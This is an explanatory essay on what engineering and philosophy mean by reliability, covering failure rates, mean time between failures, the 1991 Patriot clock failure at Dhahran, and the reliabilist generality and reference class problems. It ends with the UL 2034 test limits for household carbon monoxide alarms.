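# Technological reliability: what the word means without stated conditions, standards and failure rates

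## What a statement of reliability contains

Reliability, in engineering, is the probability that a system performs its required function, under given conditions, for a given time or number of uses. Engineers apply the word to vacuum tubes, aircraft engines, missiles and software, and treat reliability as a property with a value, much like weight or power output. In everyday speech, someone who calls a car reliable usually means that it has seldom let them down, without saying on which journeys, in which winters or over how many years. The remark may be impossible to check, because nobody has settled what would count as a failure or how many failures would prove it wrong.

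### The definition and its four parts

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets worldwide standards for electrical technology, publishes its vocabulary online as Electropedia. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. Electropedia's *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;* (2015) measures this ability as the "probability of performing as required for the time interval (t1, t2), under given conditions". Electropedia's *reliability* (2014), which covers nuclear instruments, uses "a required function" instead of "as required", with the same meaning.

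In *Reliability*, Tim Adams, an engineer at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, identifies four parts in the definition: a probability, a function, a time and a set of conditions. He writes that a reliability statement is complete when it supplies all four. His example is a TACAN, a radio navigation set for aircraft, that has a 0.9991 probability of operating as a named document requires for the next 10 hours in flight. The document defines the function, "in flight" briefly gives the conditions, and the chance of failure is 9 in 10,000. Without the words "10 hours", the figure would be nearly useless. If 0.9991 were the chance of getting through one minute, and every minute carried the same risk, the set would survive a ten-hour flight only about 58 percent of the time.

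The probability is always an estimate. Adams says a fuller statement would add an interval to the single figure, for instance 0.949 with a range from 0.899 to 0.983 at 95 percent confidence. The width of the range depends on how much testing was done.

The required function is a statement of what the system is supposed to do, precise enough to tell success from failure. A failure is any event in which the system does not do it. Somebody has to decide what counts as failure, and as Adams remarks, one person's success may be another person's failure. A radar that detects aircraft at 80 percent of its intended range may fail one specification but meet another.

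Operating conditions are everything assumed about the surroundings, load, users and upkeep. Electropedia lists the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance. Maintenance is easy to forget. If a pump has a reliability of 0.99 under monthly servicing, its reliability under yearly servicing is still unknown.

The interval in a statement of reliability can be measured in units other than clock time. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)* (2025), from a reference guide to systems engineering, allows operating cycles, miles, landings or any other measure relevant to how the item fails. Landings suit an aircraft's undercarriage better than flight hours because the strain on it comes mostly at touchdown. Electropedia adds the assumption, which most speakers leave unstated, that the item is in working order when the interval begins.

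### Where the definition came from

According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), the word acquired a technical meaning just after the First World War, when engineers compared one-, two- and four-engine aeroplanes by their accidents per hour of flight. Electronics made reliability an urgent concern. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* (Saleh and Marais, 2006) names the vacuum tube, which amplified signals before the transistor, as the catalyst for reliability engineering because it failed so often.

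*Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer, 1956), a handbook that the US Air Force sponsored, cites a report that about 70 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not operating properly in 1949. The Navy kept nine tubes in the supply line for every one in use. The Air Force could barely get 20 hours of trouble-free running from the electronics on its bombers.

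A system made of good parts can still be unreliable. Robert Lusser, a mathematician, joined the German V-1 missile programme as a consultant after its first ten missiles had reportedly all failed. He worked out that when a system needs every one of its parts, and the parts fail independently, the reliability of the system is the product of the reliabilities of the parts. A system of a hundred such parts, each 99 percent reliable, works about 37 percent of the time. A buyer of complex equipment therefore needed a reliability figure for each part and a way of combining the figures, because a description such as "high quality" could not be used in the calculation.

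In December 1950 a committee in the US defence establishment formed a group to study the problem. One of the group's recommendations was that the armed services set numerical reliability requirements. The Department of Defense followed it in August 1952 with a permanent body, the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment, or AGREE. Numerical requirements depend on a quantitative definition of reliability, but in 1956 Henney and colleagues wrote that there was still "no accepted quantitative definition" and that most people understood reliability as an ability to "take it". They proposed defining it as the probability that a part, a piece of equipment or a system will satisfactorily perform its intended function under given circumstances. A second version added the operating time.

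Their motive was practical. "Better than the last model" is not enough information for a designer to choose a circuit, a stores officer to order spares or a commander to plan a mission. According to the trade publisher Reliabilityweb, AGREE's report of 4 June 1957 assured the services that they could specify reliability, allocate it among the parts of a system and demonstrate it. By September 1964, the word had "acquired a very distinct meaning", according to *Basic Concepts of Engineering Reliability* in the Lenkurt Demodulator, a newsletter for communications engineers.

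### Failure rates and the mean time between failures

Let T be the time a unit runs before it first fails. The reliability function R(t) is the probability that T is greater than t, so it starts at 1 for a unit in working order and falls as t grows. Some writers call it the survival function.

A second quantity, the failure rate λ(t), measures the risk to units that are still running. Take all the units that have survived to time t; λ(t) is the fraction of them that fails per unit of time from then on. In symbols,

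λ(t) = −(1/R) · dR/dt.

Henney and colleagues, who call this quantity the hazard, give a table of 1,000 components on test. In the first hour 145 fail, a rate of 0.156 per hour among those still running. The rate stays almost flat at about 0.105 from the second hour to the eleventh, then climbs to 0.256 in the thirteenth and 0.680 in the fifteenth. After 17 hours five components remain. The early failures are of weak components, and the late ones are due to wear. The best-known formula in the subject applies to the flat stretch between them.

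If λ does not change with time, the equation above becomes dR/dt = −λR. Dividing by R and integrating from 0 to t, with R(0) = 1, gives ln R(t) = −λt, and so

R(t) = exp(−λt).

The average of T under this law is 1/λ. For repairable equipment, engineers call this average the mean time between failures. To estimate it, they add up the running time of all the units on test and divide by the number of failures.

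Suppose a manufacturer quotes a mean time between failures of 100,000 hours for a power supply. The failure rate is 0.00001 per hour. A year of continuous use is 8,760 hours, which gives a reliability of R = exp(−0.0876), or about 0.916. Roughly 92 units in 100 get through the year without failing.

Buyers can easily mistake 100,000 hours, which is 11.4 years, for a unit's life expectancy. Even if the failure rate stayed constant for that long, only exp(−1) of the units, about 37 percent, would run for 11.4 years without failing, and half would fail within eight years. The manufacturer also doesn't need to run any unit for a decade to get this figure, because a thousand units tested for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, with ten failures give the same result. A buyer can infer very little from such a test about a ten-year-old power supply.

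### Parts that wear out

If a unit's failure rate is constant, its chance of failing tomorrow does not depend on how long it has already run, so an old unit that still works is as good as a new one. This can be nearly true of complicated electronics with many unrelated causes of failure. Henney and colleagues describe maintenance crews who replaced every tube in a set at a fixed age, such as 1,000 hours, although about a third of the tubes removed from military equipment were still within their electrical limits. A tube that had survived its risky first 50 or 100 hours was often less likely to fail than its replacement.

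The assumption of a constant failure rate does not hold for parts that wear out or get used up. The cathode of a vacuum tube holds a limited store of electron-emitting material, so a tube that can fail only by exhausting that store has less time left with every hour of use. The failure rate of bearings, tyres and brake linings also rises with use. Reliability Education's *NSWC*, on a handbook for predicting the reliability of mechanical equipment, warns that total hours and failures are not enough in such cases, and that engineers must record when each failure happened. Load and manner of use also matter more for mechanical equipment than for electronics.

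Adams shows that a buyer who knows only the mean life of two products cannot tell which is more reliable for a given mission. In the example, both products have a mean life of 100 hours. Product A fails at a constant rate, while product B wears out, with failure times in a bell curve around 100 hours and a standard deviation of 40. For a 10-hour mission, A has a reliability of 0.905 and B of 0.988, so A is about eight times as likely to fail. For missions longer than about 121 hours, A is more reliable. For a part like B, a claim should also give the part's age at the start, since a new unit is much less likely to fail in the next ten hours than one that has already run for 90.

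### Demands and the operational profile

Hours are a poor measure for equipment that sits idle until it is needed. An airbag may never be used, and if it is, it works for only a fraction of a second, so its owner cares about the chance that it fails to inflate when it must. Engineers call this the probability of failure on demand. Adams mentions the car starter as a case where the data come as demands instead of running time. If each demand fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A starter that fails once in 1,000 attempts and is used twice a day has about a 48 percent chance of going a whole year without a failure.

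Demands differ, however, and for software this accounts for most of the difficulty in stating reliability. A program fails because it mishandles certain inputs, not because it wears out, so the number of failures depends on how often users supply those inputs. The operational profile is the record of how often each kind of input or demand occurs in actual use. Testers draw their test cases in the same proportions, so that the failures they count reflect what users will meet. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) credits this method to John Musa, one of the founders of the field, who published it in 1993.

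Suppose a payroll program fails on one ordinary payment in 10,000 and on one correction of past pay in 100. In an office where corrections make up 1 percent of the work, it fails about once in 5,000 transactions. In an office where they make up 30 percent, the same code fails about once in 330, or about fifteen times as often. A vendor who quotes the first figure to the second office is giving a true failure rate that doesn't apply to the buyer's mix of work.

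### Accuracy, availability and consistency

In ordinary talk, "reliability" can refer to several related properties, including accuracy, which is how close a result comes to the true or intended value. U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Statistical Methods of Reliability Determination* (1969) treats accuracy as reliability's "companion index" in the evaluation of missiles. A type of missile that launches, flies and detonates at every firing, but always lands a kilometre wide, is reliable but inaccurate. Accuracy becomes part of reliability only if the specification sets a maximum miss distance, so that a wider miss counts as a failure.

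Availability concerns whether a system is ready when needed, and it allows for repair. Henney and colleagues measured it as the share of all hours in which equipment is working or ready to work. They discuss specifications that require equipment on continuous duty, such as an early-warning radar, to be operable for at least 23 hours in every 24. A radar that stopped for two and a half minutes in each hour would comply, with an availability of 96 percent, but its reliability over a ten-hour watch would be zero because it would never complete one without a failure.

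Consistency means giving the same result under the same circumstances. Before the Second World War this was close to the general sense of the word, which according to Cusick meant dependability or repeatability, and it remains the usual sense in the social sciences. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* calls a ruler reliable because it measures the same thing in the same way. But cut the first centimetre off that ruler, and it will overstate every length by one centimetre with perfect consistency. If its required function is to measure to the nearest millimetre, it fails at every use. (Safety is different again, since a machine can break down without hurting anyone.)

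### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

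The Patriot's computer predicted where a target would appear next from the target's speed and the time of the last radar detection. It set a "range gate" around the predicted spot and processed only the radar returns from inside it. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert that count into a number with a fractional part to make a prediction, using registers only 24 bits long. One tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, just as one third cannot be written exactly in decimals, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick, by GAO's figures. The loss accumulated for as long as the battery stayed switched on.

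| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system lost a Scud when the gate shifted by half its width or more, which happened after the battery had been running for about 20 hours. At the time of the attack, it had been running for more than 100 hours. The 20-hour limit is extrapolated from Israeli measurements, which showed a shift of 20 percent after eight hours. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The diagnosis itself is better supported than the 20-hour limit, because GAO examined the program code and repeated the key calculations.

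None of this need have caused problems in the use the Patriot's designers expected. It was meant to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours at each site to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia it stood in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound, and the displacement of the gate grew with both the target's speed and the running time. A single success rate, averaged over freshly started batteries and ones that had run for days, would have described neither kind. The constant-rate formula would have been no more accurate, because the risk depended almost entirely on the hours since the last restart.

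The Army knew of the error before the attack. It received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February, but the software did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. On 21 February, the Patriot Project Office had warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate. The message did not give a number of hours, because officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. A restart reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds.

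## Does "reliable" mean anything without stated conditions?

In January 1991, an officer who called the Patriot's tracking reliable could have been right about a battery that moved every few hours and wrong about one that had stayed in place for four days, even though both had the same equipment and code. Cases like this have led some engineers to hold that "reliable" conveys little or no information when used alone. Their argument has four premises, which a quartz watch can illustrate.

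### The argument, premise by premise

Every technology fails in some circumstances. A watch, for example, stops when its battery runs down, and no watch survives a furnace. "Reliable" therefore has to mean something closer to "fails rarely enough" than "never fails".

How often a device fails also depends on the circumstances. The quartz crystal in a typical watch vibrates at its intended rate at about 25 °C, and more slowly when colder or hotter. The watch loses roughly a second a day at 5 °C, so it may keep worse time in a drawer on an unheated boat than on a wrist, which keeps it warm.

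What counts as a failure depends on the job. Suppose a watch gains half a second a day. An owner who uses it to catch trains won't notice that it is 15 seconds fast after a month. A navigator, however, might use the same watch to work out longitude from the time of a sun sighting. The Earth turns through one minute of longitude every four seconds, which is one nautical mile at the equator. After 40 days at sea the watch is 20 seconds fast, and if the navigator doesn't correct for this, the ship's calculated position at the equator will be off by five nautical miles.

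The acceptable failure rate also depends on the use. A watch that stops without warning once in ten years may be good enough for a commuter, but a diver who times decompression stops with it would be wise to carry a second one.

Let R(d; f, c, t) be the probability that a device d performs the function f under conditions c for a time t, and let r be the lowest probability that the user will accept. A complete claim of reliability then has the form

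R(d; f, c, t) ≥ r.

Someone who says "this watch is reliable" has specified only d, the watch. The claim is true if the other terms are filled in for the commuter and false if they are filled in for the navigator, so it has no definite truth value until someone specifies them.

The argument applies only to devices that pass on some reasonable terms and fail on others, which is nearly everything on sale. A watch with a broken mainspring or a dead circuit fails on any terms a buyer would seriously propose, so it is unreliable even when no terms are stated.

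### Meaningless, or only incomplete?

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that reliability "is meaningful only with a well-defined system failure definition", a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They are writing about AI agents, but the same requirements would apply to a pump. In the caption to a diagram of these requirements, they call them conditions for a claim to be "valid" rather than "meaningful".

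"Meaningful" and "valid" are very different standards. Under the strong form of the thesis, "X is reliable" is meaningless without stated conditions, like a sentence built around a nonsense word. Under the weak form it is incomplete, like "the station is ten minutes away" when the speaker doesn't specify on foot or by car. Listeners usually work out the missing part from the situation.

The claim that "reliable" means nothing without stated conditions is hard to defend. A visitor with a heavy suitcase who hears that a building's lift is unreliable has a good reason to ask for a room on the ground floor, which a meaningless remark could not provide. The word also makes a fixed contribution once the conditions are stated. Adding a function, a set of conditions, a period and a threshold to "reliable" produces a claim that engineers can test, while adding the same details to a nonsense word would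 not.

A definition of failure and a set of conditions settle what a speaker is asserting, while evidence, the third requirement, bears on whether anyone should believe it. If someone predicts that an untested watch will run perfectly for ten years, and it does, the prediction was meaningful and true even without evidence. Evidence is therefore a requirement for a "valid" claim, not a "meaningful" one. Evidence also gives a further reason to state conditions. Pan and colleagues point out that it holds only while the conditions stay materially the same, and a user who doesn't know the conditions cannot tell when the evidence no longer holds.

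### The comparison with "tall"

Even the weak form can look like pedantry, because people call cars, friends and weather forecasts reliable every day and have little trouble understanding one another. The philosopher Mark Heller argued in 1995 that people can use the ordinary word "reliable" this way because context settles what they mean. "Tall" works in a similar way. A 180-centimetre woman is tall for a British woman and short for a professional basketball player, but no one thinks "tall" is therefore meaningless.

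The comparison with "tall" and "expensive" works for the threshold. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, uses both words to explain why a theory that appeals to reliability need not give an exact cut-off. One of his examples is a vending machine, which is reliable if it tends to deliver the item the customer selected. How often it must do so is vague, as is the price at which a coat becomes expensive.

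But a person's height is a single number that can be measured without choosing a comparison group, so only the threshold for "tall" depends on the group. A vending machine's failure rate itself varies with the conditions of use. It might fail once in 500 purchases when customers pay with coins and once in 20 when they pay with worn banknotes. A listener who knows how much failure the speaker would tolerate still doesn't know which rate the speaker means.

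Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, make much the same distinction in their reply to Heller. They grant that the standard for calling something reliable varies with the stakes, but context would also have to settle which kind of event the speaker means, and they find that it does so only sometimes. In one of their examples, Jones can start his old car in three ways: rolling it downhill and putting it in gear, jump-starting it, or praying and turning the key. Only the first two usually work. If Jones then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, everybody knows which process he means because he has just listed the candidates, which speakers don't do in most conversations.

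In everyday life, people often share enough context that they do not need to list the conditions. Two neighbours discussing a car have the same roads, the same winters and similar journeys in mind. Problems arise when a claim reaches people who may not share that context, for instance through an advertisement, a tender document or a message to distant users. The warning to Patriot crews about "very long run times" did not give the number of hours they needed to know. Heller's point shows that "reliable" can have meaning without stated conditions, but it does not ensure that a speaker and a listener assume the same ones.

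### Reliability as a property of the object

A manufacturer might object that reliability comes from design and workmanship, so a well-made watch is reliable before anyone has decided where to wear it. Much of this is right, because the watch's seals, solder joints and cut of crystal determine how it would behave at 5 °C, at 25 °C or 50 metres under water, whether or not anyone ever takes it there.

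A comparison with boiling, which Conee and Feldman use for a related purpose, shows where the protest goes too far. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 90 °C on a mountain 3,000 metres high, so neither figure is *the* boiling point of water. But the rule that connects each pressure with a boiling temperature is a property of water, whether the water is in a sealed bottle or a pan. Similarly, a watch has a rule that connects each function, set of conditions and period with a probability of success. That rule is the function R in the formula above, and it belongs to the watch, though a single word or percentage gives at most one of its values.

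Some comparisons need no stated conditions. If one watch does at least as well as another at every temperature, depth and age, and better at some, it is more reliable. But the ranking often changes with the conditions. Adams's two products have the same mean life but swap ranks as the mission gets longer, so we can't call either one more reliable without stating the mission length.

The objection also leaves out maintenance. Two pumps that are identical when they leave the factory can have different chances of lasting a year if their owners service them differently.

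### Software that is simply right or wrong

A program does not wear out, and from the same state it always gives the same output for the same input, so it can seem odd to assign it a probability of failure. Butler and Finelli, who studied aircraft control software at NASA's Langley Research Center, raise this difficulty in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They write that faults are present in a program from the start, and that to that extent software reliability is meaningless, because "software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification".

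Their answer is that the randomness comes from outside. The surroundings of a program supply it with a sequence of inputs that nobody can predict exactly. Each input leads to a correct or an incorrect output, so errors occur at random times even though the code contains nothing random. Each input is then a demand on the program, like each turn of the key for a car starter. If each fails independently with probability p, and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of at least one failure within t hours is

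P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − exp(−Ktp).

This is the constant-rate law for hardware, with Kp as the failure rate. Take a program that fails on one input in a million. If it receives ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 in ten hours and has about a 30 percent chance of failing at least once. If the same program receives one input a minute, it handles 600 in that time, and the chance is 0.06 percent.

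The value of p also depends on the surroundings. The objection is right that the code and the specification fix F, the set of inputs that the program gets wrong. But p is the probability that the next input falls in F, and that depends on the operational profile, as it did for the payroll program in two offices with different shares of corrections. Butler and Finelli assume for simplicity that p stays constant, and they note that the analysis becomes even harder if p changes during a mission.

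The profile does not matter if a mathematical proof shows that F is empty, because p is then zero for every mixture of inputs that the specification covers. Reliability still depends on the specification, since an output can be correct under one specification and incorrect under another. It also depends on the hardware that runs the program and on the assumption that only inputs of the specified kind arrive.

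### Narrowing the conditions until anything passes

If every claim of reliability is relative to conditions, a seller can choose conditions under which the product passes. A watch that stopped permanently at ten past three is still right at ten past three, so it has never failed if that minute is the only condition. Any device that has ever worked can pass in this way, which makes the standard useless for telling reliable devices from unreliable ones.

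Philosophers ran into the same problem in the theory of knowledge. Reliabilism is a theory of what separates a justified belief from a lucky guess. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to error, while memory and good reasoning seldom do. The theory also explains why some beliefs are better justified than others. Someone who has had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpsed it from far away, because hasty looks at distant things lead to more mistakes.

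Goldman declined to say exactly how reliable a process must be to justify a belief, since the everyday idea of justification is vague on that point. He saw a harder problem in how to describe the process, which could be done broadly, as seeing, or narrowly, as seeing this goat in this light at this moment. A type of process so narrow that it has only one instance is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, depending on whether the one belief it produced was true.

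Conee and Feldman used this "generality problem" to argue against Goldman's theory. In their main example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. Her belief is plainly justified. The process behind it is an instance of vision, of identifying trees by the shape of their leaves, and of identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, since a window pane is solid. People who use their eyes are right fairly often, and people who identify a maple by its leaves are right more often. People who try to identify trees behind solid obstructions are usually wrong, because most obstructions are not transparent. The theory does not determine whether Smith's belief is justified until someone specifies which of these success rates counts.

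Conee and Feldman demand a general rule for choosing the type. The rule must give plausible verdicts and must not implicitly rely on a judgement about the quality of the evidence. Broad everyday types do badly. For example, "brief and hasty scanning" can give someone an excellent reason to believe that there is a tree in the yard, but a very poor reason to believe that it has a certain number of leaves.

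Narrow types fail as the stopped watch would suggest. One proposal assigns beliefs to the same type only if they have exactly the same causes, starting with the features of the experience that prompted them. Conee and Feldman imagine that Jones counts the notches on the edge of a leaf, divides by six, which he considers the "tree number", and gets nine, which he considers the magic number for elms. He correctly concludes that the tree is an elm, and he would not have seen that leaf on any other tree. His process, described this narrowly, never goes wrong, so the theory has to count his numerology as a source of justified belief. The proposal also makes every belief in a mathematical truth perfectly reliable, even a guess.

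The philosopher William Alston suggests that a process is reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths over a wide range of the situations "we typically encounter". Requiring a wide range rules out the crudest ways of narrowing the conditions, such as counting only one minute of the day. But the definition doesn't specify who "we" are, or whether fatigue, drunkenness or space travel is typical. It also applies only after someone has chosen the type of process.

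Conee and Feldman judged the prospects of a solution to the generality problem "worse than bleak", and in 2026 Beddor still listed it among the main challenges to reliabilism. Michael Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, not only reliabilism, because anyone who defends a belief by pointing to a reliable way of reasoning must say why that description of the reasoning is the relevant one. Conee replied in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013) that the problem is specific to process reliabilism and that Bishop's examples do not show that it affects every theory.

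### The reference class problem

Probability theory has an older version of this problem. Suppose a waterworks operator wants to know the chance that a particular pump will fail within a year, and has three sets of records.

| Class of pumps | Pumps | Failures in a year | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pumps of this model | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
| Those that handle gritty water | 150 | 18 | 12% |
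| Those that handle gritty water and get one service a year | 6 | 1 | 17% |

The pump belongs to all three classes. Each percentage is correct for its class, but none is singled out as this pump's chance of failure. This is the reference class problem. An event's probability depends on the class we put it in, and every event belongs to many classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. His advice rules out the six pumps in the last row, because one failure in six gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 64 percent for the true failure rate.

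In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that the problem arises for every version of a probability theory that can guide what people expect and how they act. Writers on probability had long regarded it as a defect of the frequency theory alone, which identifies a probability with the share of cases in a class where the event occurs. Hájek divided the problem in two. The first part is about what probabilities there are, and he held that it disappears once people accept that a probability always relates an event to a condition. The pump then has no unconditional chance of failure, only a chance given the model, a chance given the model and gritty water, and so on. The second part, which he conceded was unsolved, is about which of these probabilities a person should act on.

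Hájek's first answer, like the engineers' definition of reliability, makes the conditions part of the quantity. It also explains why the generality problem troubles engineers less than it troubles Goldman. Smith's belief is justified or unjustified whether or not anyone asks about it, so a theory of justification must find the one process type that agrees with that fact. There is no comparable fact about a pump for its reliability to match. Its operator has a particular use in mind, and the class that matters is the one that resembles that use.

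Two rules limit which conditions a seller can usefully state. First, a person must be able to recognise the conditions without already knowing whether the device has worked. A watch stopped at ten past three is right at that time, but its owner would need a second watch to know when to look at it. Second, the seller must fix the conditions before counting the failures. A count made after a manufacturer has set a temperature range is evidence about that range, whereas a manufacturer that sets the range after seeing the failures can exclude them all and guarantee a perfect record. A seller who follows both rules can still state conditions that are too narrow for the buyer, but the buyer will be able to notice.

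### Measuring over inputs like the one at hand

An operational profile describes a whole stream of uses, but someone with a single output, such as one label on one image, needs to know how far to trust it. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, treats this question as a problem for reliabilism and uses machine learning programs as his test case.

In his simplest example, a program labels a picture as containing a dog. The user can't see the picture and knows only that the developers tested the program and found it accurate. Is the user justified in believing the label? The program may have been over 90 percent accurate in the test, but its accuracy over every possible input would be very low, because most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static, which it would still label as something. It can also mislabel real photographs, for instance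 when a vehicle appears in an unusual pose. And its training can go out of date, as happened to programs for predicting retail demand when the covid-19 pandemic changed what people bought.

If reliability meant success over all possible inputs, hardly anyone could gain a justified belief from such a program. Buijsman finds this implausible, because the programs do well on many of the inputs for which people use them. He concludes that the right measure is success over a smaller, local range of inputs, and he extends the conclusion to eyesight, testimony and every other source of belief. The argument depends heavily on his judgement about the user, and a reader who thinks that a person with so little information should not believe the program at all can reject the argument.

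Buijsman gives a two-step argument against the obvious alternative, which is to keep the full range and describe the user's process more specifically. The process would then be "believing this program about well-lit photographs of upright animals", and it would have a high success rate over all inputs of that kind.

Most solutions to the generality problem sort processes by what goes on in the believer's mind or by the evidence the believer has. By that test, a user who believes what the program reports goes through the same process every time, because the user cannot see whether the picture was clear or strange. An account by the philosopher James Beebe allows finer divisions because it splits a process by any factor that affects how often it succeeds, but this splitting has no natural stopping point.

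Buijsman borrows an example in which a person tries to multiply two numbers by adding them. Among positive whole numbers, this method gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. It is right once in a trillion cases if both numbers can be anything up to a million, once in 100 if they can go up to ten, once in four if they can go up to two, and every time if the only case is 2 × 2. Each restriction changes the success rate, so each counts as a relevant factor. Sorting cases by every such factor leaves one process that is always right and another that is always wrong, so "reliable" means only "correct on this occasion".

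His own range avoids this because success plays no part in drawing it. One limit concerns the content of the belief. If the program reports a hammer, the range consists of cases in which it reports a hammer and cases in which it should have done so, so that missed hammers count against it. The other limit is that the inputs must resemble the actual one. As an example of how to measure resemblance, he gives a formula from work on explaining the decisions of algorithms:

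distance(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / mₖ.

Here x and x′ are two inputs, and xₖ is the kth measurement in x, such as the brightness of one pixel or the income on a loan application. The typical spread of that measurement is mₖ. Dividing by the spread keeps an income in the tens of thousands from outweighing an age in the tens. Adding instead of multiplying now fails, as it should, because any range of reasonable size around 2 × 2 includes 2 × 3 and 3 × 3, where adding gives the wrong answer.

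Programs that classify faces as male or female show what the local range adds. Buijsman cites accuracies of about 99 percent for white men and 65.3 percent for the group with the worst results. If nine in ten of the faces a program receives come from the first group and the rest from the second, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.653, or about 96 percent. An office can use that figure to predict its total number of errors, but a person who has to act on the label for one face should use the figure for faces like it, which is about 99 percent or 65.3 percent depending on the group.

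Buijsman also considers measuring reliability under "normal circumstances", a proposal by the philosopher Peter Graham. The faces the program handles badly are normal faces, so this range would combine the two groups again. If "normal" instead means "like the training data", it leaves out ordinary cases that the developers forgot to collect. The designers' intentions are also a poor guide, because designers can hope for more than they achieve or build something that works well on tasks they never considered.

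Buijsman's proposal has gaps, some of which he acknowledges. To handle a case from David Henderson and Terence Horgan, he adds that success within the range must not be accidental. In their case, Fortuna has seen one barn in her life, a yellow one, and now takes every yellow building for a barn. She is in a region full of fake barns where all the yellow buildings are real barns, so she is always right there, by luck. Buijsman leaves a full account of "non-accidental" to later work. He also doesn't specify the size of the range, beyond saying that it should be reasonably large but not too large. The choice of distance measure matters just as much. Turning a photograph of a bus on its side changes most of its pixels, so the formula puts the two images far apart even though they look nearly the same to a person. Two careful people could apply his method to the same output and get different figures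 unless they first agreed on a distance measure and the size of the range.

### Relative but not subjective

People choose the function, the conditions and the acceptable failure rate, but whether a device is reliable by that standard depends on the device and its surroundings. The commuter and the navigator hold a watch to different standards, and either can be wrong about whether it meets them. The crew at Dhahran trusted their battery, but it failed to track the Scud.

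No measurement of a soup will prove a diner wrong about whether it is delicious, but measurement can settle a disagreement about whether a watch is reliable once the terms are clear. If the commuter calls a watch reliable and the navigator calls it unreliable, they may not be disagreeing, and they can find out by explaining what each of them means. Suppose they agree to ask whether the watch will stay within ten seconds of the correct time for 40 days at 5 °C. If one still says yes and the other no, one of them is wrong, and they can find out which by keeping the watch in a refrigerator at that temperature and checking it against a time signal.

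The choice of conditions can also be criticized. A maker who tests watches only at 25 °C and sells them to polar expeditions may report an accurate reliability figure, but it doesn't show how reliable the watches are in polar cold.

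## What counts as a failure, and how many are acceptable

The owner of a watch can decide how many seconds of error a day are too many. For a product that people buy to protect their lives, a committee usually decides what is good enough and publishes a standard, a document that sets out how to test the product and which results pass.

### A pass-or-fail line for carbon monoxide alarms

Carbon monoxide is a poisonous gas with no colour or smell, which stoves, boilers and car engines can give off when they burn fuel. The testing company Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published its first standard for household carbon monoxide alarms, UL 2034, in 1992. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *New Standard For Carbon Monoxide Detectors Can Save Hundreds Of Lives*, the standard is meant to ensure that detectors sound before people breathe hazardous levels of the gas.

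The word "hazardous" is too vague to test an alarm against, so a laboratory needs a concentration and a time. Carbon monoxide harms people by binding to haemoglobin, which then can't carry oxygen. According to the alarm maker BRK, the standard's alarm points correspond to about 10 percent of a person's haemoglobin being bound in this way. A high concentration reaches that level in minutes and a low one in hours, so the standard sets a separate time window for each concentration, measured in parts per million (ppm).

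| Carbon monoxide (ppm) | Alarm must stay silent for | Alarm must sound within |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 days | no requirement |
| 70 | 60 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 150 | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 400 | 4 minutes | 15 minutes |

The standard also sets the operating conditions. According to the *Standards Update Notice* (2023), the testing company Intertek's list of revised clauses, the alarm sits in a chamber at 20 to 26 °C, with 30 to 70 percent humidity, normal oxygen levels and barely moving air. Separate tests cover knocks, power surges and other temperatures.

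Knowing an alarm's purpose is not enough to tell whether it passes under these limits. At 70 ppm, an alarm that sounds after 50 minutes fails, although it gives more warning than the standard requires, while one that sounds after three hours and 50 minutes passes. The public may expect something else, because UL Standards & Engagement, which now maintains UL 2034, tells householders that certified alarms will sound when the level exceeds 70 ppm for one hour. One hour is the earliest time the standard permits, and the latest is four hours.

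According to First Alert's *Smoke and CO Alarm Certifications Explained*, 70 ppm is the lowest carbon monoxide concentration at which an alarm must sound. If a faulty boiler holds a bedroom at 60 ppm all winter, an alarm can stay silent and still comply. The standard also forbids displays from showing readings below 30 ppm.

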